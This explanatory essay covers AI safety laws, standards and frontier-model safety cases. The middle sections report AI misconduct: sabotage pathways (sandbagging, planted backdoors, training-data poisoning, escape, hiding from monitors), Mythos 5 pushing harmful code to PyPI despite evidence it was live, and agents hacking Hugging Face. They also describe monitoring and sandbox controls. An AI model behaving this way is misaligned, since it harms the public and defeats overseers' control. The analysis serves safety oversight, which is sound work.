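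California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither law requires the developer to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately.

Developers must follow their own frameworks. In New York, a developer that doesn't can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An oil platform's operator must similarly follow its safety case, but a regulator has to accept that case first. In California and New York, no one has to accept the framework, so developers have an incentive to promise little. A New York bill would address this by requiring a state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

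Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law firm Akerman explains that auditors will determine whether developers keep to their stated protocols. This should catch a company that skips a test it promised, but it will do less about one whose framework never included the test.

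The deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary more than the frameworks do.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Illinois | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

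In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The rules also differ in what they count as an incident. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has five days to report it under the EU Code. In California and New York, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it. But both states count it as an incident when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. Under the EU Code, this might count only as a near miss, which could require an update to the model report but not an incident report. A company that operates in all these places needs records detailed enough to decide which definitions an event meets, and for some events it has only two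 or three days to do so.

### Two voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, and considers how its systems could affect individuals and society. For each control listed in the standard, such as recording where data came from, it gives its reasons for including or leaving it out. It also carries out internal audits, and senior managers review the results.

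An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate applies to the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe. A company could have an excellent procedure for assessing risks and still assess one of them badly. The standard's role is therefore closer to that of DO-178C's planning and quality assurance records than to that of a safety case. Such records still give a reviewer more reason to trust the company's test results.

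UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, applies to individual products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving vehicles. The maker must write a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, so the maker chooses its own criteria and has to defend them.

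UL 4600 differs from an ordinary goal-based standard because it has long lists of points for the safety case to address, on subjects such as machine learning, sensors, maintenance, and interaction with pedestrians and other road users. Some points are mandatory, some are optional, and the maker can leave out the rest if it gives a reason or if they do not fit the product.

Engineers building a delivery robot that drives on pavements may analyse collisions thoroughly without considering what happens if a worker refits a camera at a slight angle after cleaning it. A list that includes maintenance prompts them to consider this and either argue that the robot is still safe or change the design. Such lists make a safety case less likely to omit a hazard. But they draw on experience with vehicles, and anyone writing a similar list for frontier models would have much less experience to use.

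### One document for several laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the published framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office. It does not mention the New York or Illinois laws, although New York's list of topics is almost identical to California's. Other developers could also use one document for several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft by an AI evaluation group, also draws on both the EU Code and SB 53.

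OpenAI combines the laws partly by using "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. OpenAI's example is a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. California's definition also counts serious injuries, so a chemical attack that injured 60 people and killed none could meet the law's threshold but not the example's. OpenAI's wider definition still covers such an attack, but staff who remembered only the figures might overlook it.

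The framework addresses four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each risk except manipulation has three tiers. For example, at the second tier for weapons, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. At the third, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself with suitable equipment.

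The EU Code requires tiers to be measurable. OpenAI says it sets the relevant test scores in advance and then makes an overall judgement, but the public document gives no scores, so an outsider cannot tell which result would move a model up a tier. The scores may be in the version the AI Office receives.

Manipulation is a bigger gap. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It may be right, since a campaign to mislead voters depends on how many people use the model and for what. But the framework gives no criterion for when the risk would be too high, so a reader cannot check whether OpenAI has stayed within its limits.

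Some of OpenAI's commitments are also looser than the Code's. The Code requires a developer to update the model report for its most capable models every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If OpenAI connected an otherwise unchanged model to laboratory equipment, the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI separately promises an update if a new connection to its systems materially increases risk. That promise would probably cover this example, but it leaves the company to decide what is material.

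OpenAI uses the same model report for the EU and for California's transparency report. In its framework, the company commits to documenting why each model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might fail, but the reasoning itself belongs in each model's report. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone who wants to know how the company decides whether to release a model has to read both.

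## Safety arguments for frontier models

The developer of a frontier model usually has to argue that something will not happen, for example that the model will not sabotage the company's own research or help a terrorist make a virus. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted such arguments into types, three of which matter most. Feakins and colleagues describe how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then built templates and sketches from this classification.

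| Argument | Claim | Evidence it needs | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harm, even with expert help | Failure on tasks easier than the harmful act, after testers have tried hard to get the best out of the model | A more capable model, or one that underperforms on purpose |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and restrictions would prevent the harm | Skilled attacks on the safeguards, and a record of every route to the model | A route with no safeguard, or safeguards that fail together |
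| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but will not try | Good behaviour in varied tests, studies of the model's internal workings, and knowledge of what its training rewarded | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

Clymer and colleagues also proposed that developers might one day defer to trusted AI advisers, but developers could do this only if they already had a trustworthy model.

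### Why the inability argument wears out

While a model is weak, inability is the easiest type of safety argument to make. If a model still gets essential laboratory steps wrong after experts spend weeks helping it, it hardly matters whether its filters work. Once the model passes the test, the developer can no longer use it as evidence of inability, although passing an easy task doesn't prove that the model could help make a weapon.

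In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. It had committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgements of capability. By August, the company's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the company's report means for cybersecurity. Models scored so highly that the tests could no longer show how much better a new one was.

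A developer can then base its safety argument on safeguards, but the argument has to cover every route to the model. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. More tests of the filters would not have revealed this gap, because the filters were not running on those conversations, but a list of everyone who could use the models, with the filters on each route, might have.

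Trustworthiness is the hardest type of safety argument to support, because the evidence has to show what a capable model would do if it had a real chance to cause harm. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined some arguments for more capable models, but the company stressed that these were only sketches. A full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally set an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

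### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk report, published on 14 August 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to combine these arguments. The 186-page report describes the situation as of 15 July. One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. That part covers Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally.

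Anthropic considers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. It lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
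- escaping to outside computers and operating there
- running unnoticed on the company's own computers
- undermining research at other AI companies
- undermining decisions in major governments

The argument then makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose without leaving signs.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
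3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations, and that nobody has noticed, has a low expected harm.
5. Anthropic would probably stop harm from known or situation-specific misalignment in time.
6. It is somewhat likely to stop harm from general misalignment that it had not noticed.
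7. The risk from pathways missing from the list is low.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic adds up the risks from three kinds of accidental misalignment and the risks in Claims 7 and 8. For each accidental kind, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the chance that nobody stops it. It rates each factor in words.

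| Kind of misalignment | It exists | Harm it would cause | Nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and general | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and situation-specific | Combined with the next column | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

This layout shows which claims most affect the estimate. For general misalignment, the estimate depends almost entirely on Claim 3, because Anthropic expresses much less confidence that it could stop such a model.

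### The claim that carries the most weight

Claim 1 is not in the table, but most of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, partly because it has looked for it and found none. This is good evidence only if the search would have detected a misaligned model.

How much a clean test record lowers the chance that a model is severely misaligned depends on how likely the tests were to expose the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 10% before any testing. If the tests would expose such a model 95% of the time, a clean record reduces the chance to about 0.6%. If they would expose it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%.

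A model that can hide from tests can probably hide from monitors too. If the chance that nobody stops it also rose, from 10% to 50%, the product of the two factors would be nearly 50 times as high. This is another case of the problem of shared causes, because two of the numbers that Anthropic multiplies can be wrong for the same reason.

Claim 1 is also an inability argument, but about a model's inability to hide rather than to cause harm, so it too will weaken as models improve. A supporting point under Claim 4, that current models are not capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right, will weaken for the same reason.

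Claim 3 has other support. Mythos 5 and Model 2 were trained similarly to earlier models, in which Anthropic had found no severe general misalignment. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the misbehavior was obvious. Anthropic also thinks it highly unlikely that a model would start misbehaving in use without showing any sign of it in training. These training experiments are useful, but they cover only the methods the researchers tried, and a much larger training run might produce less obvious misbehavior.

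Under Claim 5, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would make many attempts, many of them where the company was watching, and that the company would notice at least one and fix the problem. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of noticing each attempt, it would catch at least one of five about 92% of the time. But this assumes that the chances are independent. A model that always used the same unwatched route could make all five attempts without anyone noticing.

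Anthropic admits several weak points in its safety argument. It says a model that quietly holds back effort is inherently hard to catch. The company had not reviewed the transcripts of an AI Security Institute incident involving Mythos 5 when it published the report. It had also become less confident in the evidence from models it had deliberately made misaligned after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

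The support for the last two claims is thinner. Claim 7 rests largely on Anthropic having looked hard for other pathways. That is still better than assuming the list is complete, because a reviewer can challenge it by proposing a ninth pathway. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to plant misalignment without being caught, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The motive argument is more convincing for an employee than for a hostile government that might expect to control the result.

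### Why the rating rose

In February, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from a later model, Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for previous models, and warned that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

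In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public library that supplies most of the Python software people install. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers altered the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

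A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, citing the company's own account, says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The incidents weaken the argument for at least two claims. An attack on a public software repository is worse than the behaviour one would hope to find under Claim 2, and a three-month delay is evidence against the monitoring in Claim 5. The incidents also reveal a problem that Claim 1 does not cover. Mythos 5 had written its reasoning where people could read it, so even if no model can hide misbehaviour, a company can still miss it because nobody reads the record in time.

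Anthropic was therefore right to raise the rating. But since the ratings are words, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

### How a system card differs

A system card reports many of the same findings without joining them into one argument. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos 5 also covers Fable 5, a version of the model with extra safeguards for general use. On 25 June, the company corrected the card's summary, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Seven weeks later, the risk report rated the risk "low" again, this time because of the incidents.

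Suppose a developer finds that a model sometimes deletes files without permission. In a system card, the developer might report how often this happened and compare the figure with the previous model's. In a risk report like Anthropic's, it would also have to decide whether the behaviour is a known misalignment with limited consequences, which belongs under Claim 2, or a sign of something more general, which would weaken Claim 3. The reader can then disagree with a particular step in the argument. EU law also requires model reports to give reasons, but it doesn't require an argument divided into claims.

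Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a company that publishes only system cards would disclose nothing about a model like Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios. Most of the eight pathways could do damage before any customer used the model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so many mistakes that it could have kept quiet. The public version of such a report may still omit material that outside reviewers can see. For instance, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the February report.

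### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 cover an earlier stage, reinforcement learning. In August, OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In the guidelines, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

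The documentation covers three groups of safeguards, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- **Alignment training.** People and AI agents check the training tasks for loopholes, so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating. The developer tracks how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets thresholds that block the run.
- **Containment.** Testers use saved versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model can touch. The developer keeps transcripts in storage that nobody can edit.
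- **Monitoring.** Monitors look for misaligned actions as they happen. A serious alert goes to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders penalized reasoning that revealed cheating, the model might learn to cheat without revealing it there, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

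*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes in more detail who checks the documentation. A colleague who did not write the safety case first looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents the findings in a "dissent report". The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

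The dissent report does some of what Haddon-Cave wanted from a "risk case", because someone has the job of finding out why the system might be dangerous. The three vetoes are not fully independent, because the people who hold them work for the same company, feel the same commercial pressure and read the same document. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggests giving vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, which would at least spread the power beyond one level of management.

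The senior leader responsible for a run answers for its safety case in performance reviews. Auditors must have enough access to check that its claims are true. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. These rules help keep the safety case in force after approval, when a training team might otherwise ignore it.

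thezvi would also treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since a blocked escape is evidence about the model as well as about the sandbox. If the company counted only successful escapes, a stronger sandbox would make the model look better aligned.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Safety cases are also difficult to write during training because the model keeps changing, whereas an aircraft's design stays the same while engineers write about it. An approved safety case has to remain valid for versions of the model that do not yet exist, so much of it must cover the sandbox, the monitors and the conditions for stopping.

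In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally, and they were partly in force. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier models use the name of an engineering method but too little of its substance. Developers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries, but that record does not support safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries use.

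Aerospace companies test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues complain that in much of the work on frontier models, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and argues that it is safe to release. They want developers to start with a list of hazardous events and show what they did about each one during development, at release and afterwards.

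A model learns about dangerous substances from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all of that material. The developer can use human ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests, then add further safeguards because this training is imperfect. But training on human ratings can also make the model flatter its users. A test of weapons knowledge would not reveal this side effect, and someone responsible for the risk has to accept it.

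The complaint about timing is a fair criticism of much of the early work, but less so of Buhl and colleagues, who discussed safety cases for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. Events have also supported the complaint. Mythos 5 attacked PyPI during a test, so a safety case that began at release would have come too late. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* observed that risks were now emerging during development.

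OpenAI's guidelines largely answer this complaint. They cover decisions made during training, and the rule on hiding the model's reasoning from graders is the kind of design decision that Feakins and colleagues want to see. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case by stage. Monitors for a released model also depend on the rule about hiding reasoning. If the safety cases for training and release are separate documents, someone might relax the rule to improve a model's scores without knowing that the monitors depend on it. The guidelines also start from safeguards instead of hazards, so they do not show which protections apply to a particular harm.

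Anthropic's August report does better on hazards. Its eight pathways are close to what engineers would call hazardous events, and it argues that the list is sufficient. It also covers a model that the company used only internally. The criticism applies more to its reasoning. It cites training mainly as a reason to expect the new models to resemble the old ones. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) discussed the incentives that training creates, which is a step towards explaining why a model should behave well. But the August argument still relies heavily on the company not having found severe misalignment. An engineer would also want to know which training decisions made each pathway less likely, and what evidence there is that they worked.

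### Do the older methods fit?

One reply is that nobody knows how to do what the engineers are asking for. Long (2026) makes this argument from inside York's own safety research community, in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, then state the conditions in which it will work, usually concentrating on its intended use. Long argues that when the system is a highly capable AI, each step raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

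The boundary between an AI system and its surroundings can be unclear. If a coding agent writes a program and leaves it running on a customer's server, the program could belong to either. Long notes that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks for which the designer is responsible, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer can't control. Both mistakes are easy to make with an agent that can write software, send messages and start other agents.

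Engineers' methods also rely on experience of failure. A pump maker can look up how often batteries run down, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply here. They also point out that if every model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, and extinction counts as infinitely severe, multiplying probability by severity gives every model an infinite risk. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the company keeps reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids multiplying by infinity, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate when the possible loss is so large.

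For frontier models, the lack of a defined use is a more serious problem than the lack of failure rates. Aviation has no failure rates for software either, and DO-178C relies on a disciplined process instead. That process works because someone has written down what the software must do, and nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose assistant. Developers can still list the people and systems a model can reach, record decisions about its training, and note which safeguards depend on each other, without needing a theory of agency.

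Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If companies had to produce such cases before release, the decisions would rest on unprincipled judgement under strong pressure to continue, and a dangerous model might be approved. He shares the York view that there are dangers besides release, since thieves could steal a company's research even if it never released a model.

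This is a strong objection to treating an approved safety case as permission to proceed, but a weaker one to writing a safety case, provided that reviewers can conclude that its argument fails. A regulator learns more from Anthropic's admission that it is only "somewhat" likely to stop a generally misaligned model than from a rating alone.

### Two attempts to bridge the gap

Researchers have proposed two ways to adapt the older methods to open-ended models. In 2025, Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the York criticism, and colleagues published the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy, integrated because it brings the technical and social parts together, and grounded because it keeps established principles such as matching the effort to the risk. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published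 reusable templates with claims, arguments and evidence for common problems in AI.

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to draft the letters that patients take home. An author using the BIG argument would start with the hospital and its patients. One hazard is that a letter leaves out a change in medication. The author would work out what the doctor, the record system and the model must each do to prevent this, using methods such as AMLAS for the learned component. The argument would also have to cover new kinds of behaviour from the model, such as inventing a diagnosis.

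An author using the templates would start with the kind of claim that needs support. With one template, the author might compare the model's letters with doctors' letters and count the serious omissions in each, because there is no single correct letter to check against. Another template would show which evidence the hospital has to collect again when the developer replaces the model with a new version.

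| | BIG argument | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The whole system and the people it affects | A recurring type of claim about an AI system |
| Main strength | Connects the model's behaviour to harm in a real setting | Saves work and makes cases easier to compare and update |
| Main weakness | Needs someone to describe the setting | Can look complete when a hazard is missing |

Inexperienced authors may fill in every box of a template without asking whether the boxes suit their system. For a similar reason, Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards. But a small company with no safety engineers would probably write a better case with a template than without one. The hospital could use both methods, with the BIG argument to find the hazards and templates for the claims about the model.

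The model's developer has a harder task, because it does not know about the hospital. It could write a safety argument about the model alone and state its assumptions, for example that a professional checks any medical text before a patient relies on it. The hospital could then include that argument in its own safety case and show that a doctor reads every letter. If it later sent the letters automatically, it could see from the written assumption that the developer's argument no longer applied. But a written assumption protects only users who read it, and most people who ask a general-purpose model about their medicines have no safety case.

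## How much confidence a safety document can support

A reader of a safety document needs to know how likely harm is and how far to trust that estimate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that 95% of such predictions come true. That figure measures how far to trust the forecast, which is separate from what the forecast says about the weather.

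Doubt about an estimate can matter more than the estimate itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two, where *c* is the reader's confidence in the argument:

overall risk = *c* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *c*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a fatal accident at one in a million, and reviewers are 99% sure its argument is right. If it is wrong, they think the chance could be one in 1,000. The overall risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a bad argument. A safer design that lowered the safety case's estimate to one in 10 million would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million, while raising confidence in the original argument to 99.9% would reduce it to about two in a million.

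An author who doesn't have enough confidence in a safety claim can replace it with a weaker one. For example, Barrett and colleagues replace the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of losses above a stated sum is below a stated level.

### What testing can show

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* trials without failure is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 5%, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

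Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, as in the earlier example of two safeguards. A system whose true failure rate is one in 10,000 would still pass this test one time in 20. If the testers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same limit. If engineers then correct the fault, the result is a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

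Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is far too low to verify by testing. Supporting it with tests would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many.

Engineers can test hardware parts separately. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. To support the figure for one part, engineers need 300,000 hours of testing, which takes about four months with 100 copies on test benches. Two copies of the same program do not fail independently, because both contain the same mistakes.

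Aviation relies on the disciplined software development that DO-178C requires, and then on experience in service. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can combine their confidence in a system with a record of failure-free use to estimate the worst case. For example, a strict process might make engineers 99% sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe, and a fleet of 1,000 airliners might then fly for a year, or three million hours, without a catastrophe.

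If the program does have such a fault, it is unlikely to be frequent, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared by now. A very rare fault would add little risk. The worst case is a fault that occurs about once in three million hours, which has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first three million. The chance of a catastrophe in the next hour is then at most about 1% × 37% × one in three million, or roughly one in 800 million.

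The year of flying alone would support a limit of only one in a million, so most of the assurance comes from the engineers' 99% confidence. If they were only 90% sure, the worst case would be about one in 76 million. The 99% is a judgement, because nobody has measured how often the strictest process produces software free of such faults. The flight record also doesn't exist until passengers have flown for the first year.

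Barrett and colleagues call aviation's approach indirect, because a company supports a claim about probability by showing that it followed a standard. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

Aviation also accepts less confidence where a failure would do less harm. Rushby counts 33 objectives that need an independent check at Level A, but only five at Level D. He thinks an argument can stay sound when a standard allows weaker evidence for the same claims, but he objects to dropping a claim that the conclusion needs. The standard should also weaken the evidence evenly, in his view, because the weakest item probably limits the whole argument.

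### Adding up a long argument

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. With 20 claims, the chance is about 36%. To be 95% confident that all ten are true, reviewers would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

A long argument can be weak even when each step looks solid. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. But claims are rarely independent. If the same team produced all the evidence, the claims may tend to be true or false together. Without knowing how they are related, a reviewer can say only that the chance that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two claims are ever false together, and 95% if all ten are always true or false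 together.

Barrett and colleagues note that the calculation also penalises thoroughness. Replacing one claim held at 95% with five smaller claims each held at 98% reduces the result to 90%, even though the smaller claims are easier to check. A false claim also does not necessarily lead to an accident. If the inspector missed a gap in the factory press's cage, the operators may still never put a hand through it.

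Multiplying confidences misleads most when the claims support each other. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend either multiplying confidences or adding up doubts. In 2025, they stopped recommending either method for general use, because the results were always very low and hardly depended on the argument's structure. They now choose a calculation according to how the claims are related. The table shows their results for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

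| How the claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 100% minus the three doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, using 89% and 95% for the later claims once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
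| All support the same conclusion, with completely overlapping evidence | Highest of the three | 90% |
| All support the same conclusion, with independent evidence | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore produce almost any answer from 55% to 99.7%, and the author has to justify the choice of row. The average estimates how much of the total concern the evidence has addressed, while the product estimates the chance that every hazard is under control.

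### Looking for reasons to doubt

Another way to judge an argument is to list the reasons it might be wrong and try to eliminate them. Rushby traces this idea to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that a theory becomes more believable as reasons for doubting it disappear. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) is an early work on a version for safety engineers, now called eliminative argumentation.

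One measure of confidence in an assurance case is the number of defeaters (doubts about the argument) resolved out of the number identified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the author has resolved nine of ten. Rushby objects that this is not a probability and that an author can inflate it by adding doubts that are easy to answer. The one unresolved doubt may also be serious enough to invalidate the argument.

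*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method that combines the search for defeaters with an ordinary argument for the claim. For example, the maker of the infusion pump described earlier claims that when a nurse presses a digit key once, the pump registers one digit. The machine test on new and worn keypads found no extra digits.

The maker first has to ask how much the test result should change its engineers' confidence, because high confidence after a test means little if they were just as confident before it. Suppose they were 80% confident beforehand that the pump didn't have the defect, and that a good pump would certainly pass while a defective one would pass 20% of the time. A clean result would then raise their confidence to 95%. If they had tested only new keypads, a defective pump might have passed 90% of the time, and the same result would have raised their confidence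 only to 82%.

The maker then looks for defeaters, which come in three kinds:

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim. A hospital has reported a pump that registered 100 when a nurse typed 10.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. The technicians wore down the keypads with a machine, which may not damage the contacts in the way that years of use do.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. The test machine presses each key squarely, but nurses often catch the edge, and the contacts may then bounce for longer.

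Until the maker has resolved all three, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the pump is safe.

Suppose the maker finds that the pump in the hospital's report was running old software without the key delay. It repeats the test on keypads from pumps that hospitals have used for five years, and again finds no extra digits. But when nurses try these keypads, some contacts bounce for 55 milliseconds, and the software waits only 40. The undercutting defeater is correct, so the maker has to change the pump. It increases the delay to 70 milliseconds, checks that the pump still keeps up with fast typists, and runs all the tests again.

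Analysis is sometimes a better reply to a defeater than more testing. Rushby considers software that might fail only in runs longer than any the testers tried. Its maker could prove mathematically that the software works in runs of any length, or show that the software carries nothing over from one cycle to the next, so that a long run is no different from a short one. The Therac-25's software would have failed that second check because its counter carried over between cycles.

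Some doubts will remain, such as how a keypad behaves after 15 years. The maker has to assess the risk from each and accept it openly. Small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable, but 100 would not be. They calculate a probability only after this stage.

The maker has no rule for deciding when its list of defeaters is complete. Rushby sees this as a reason to keep the positive argument central, because the best objections come from people who understand how the system is supposed to work.

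### Formulas that give strange answers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve published ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. They reproduced the published examples where they could, changed the inputs and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three this way because the papers proposing them offered no usable example.

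One technique calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that its list of hazards was complete. Cutting confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Someone who distrusts the list that much has little idea what other hazards there are, so they should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

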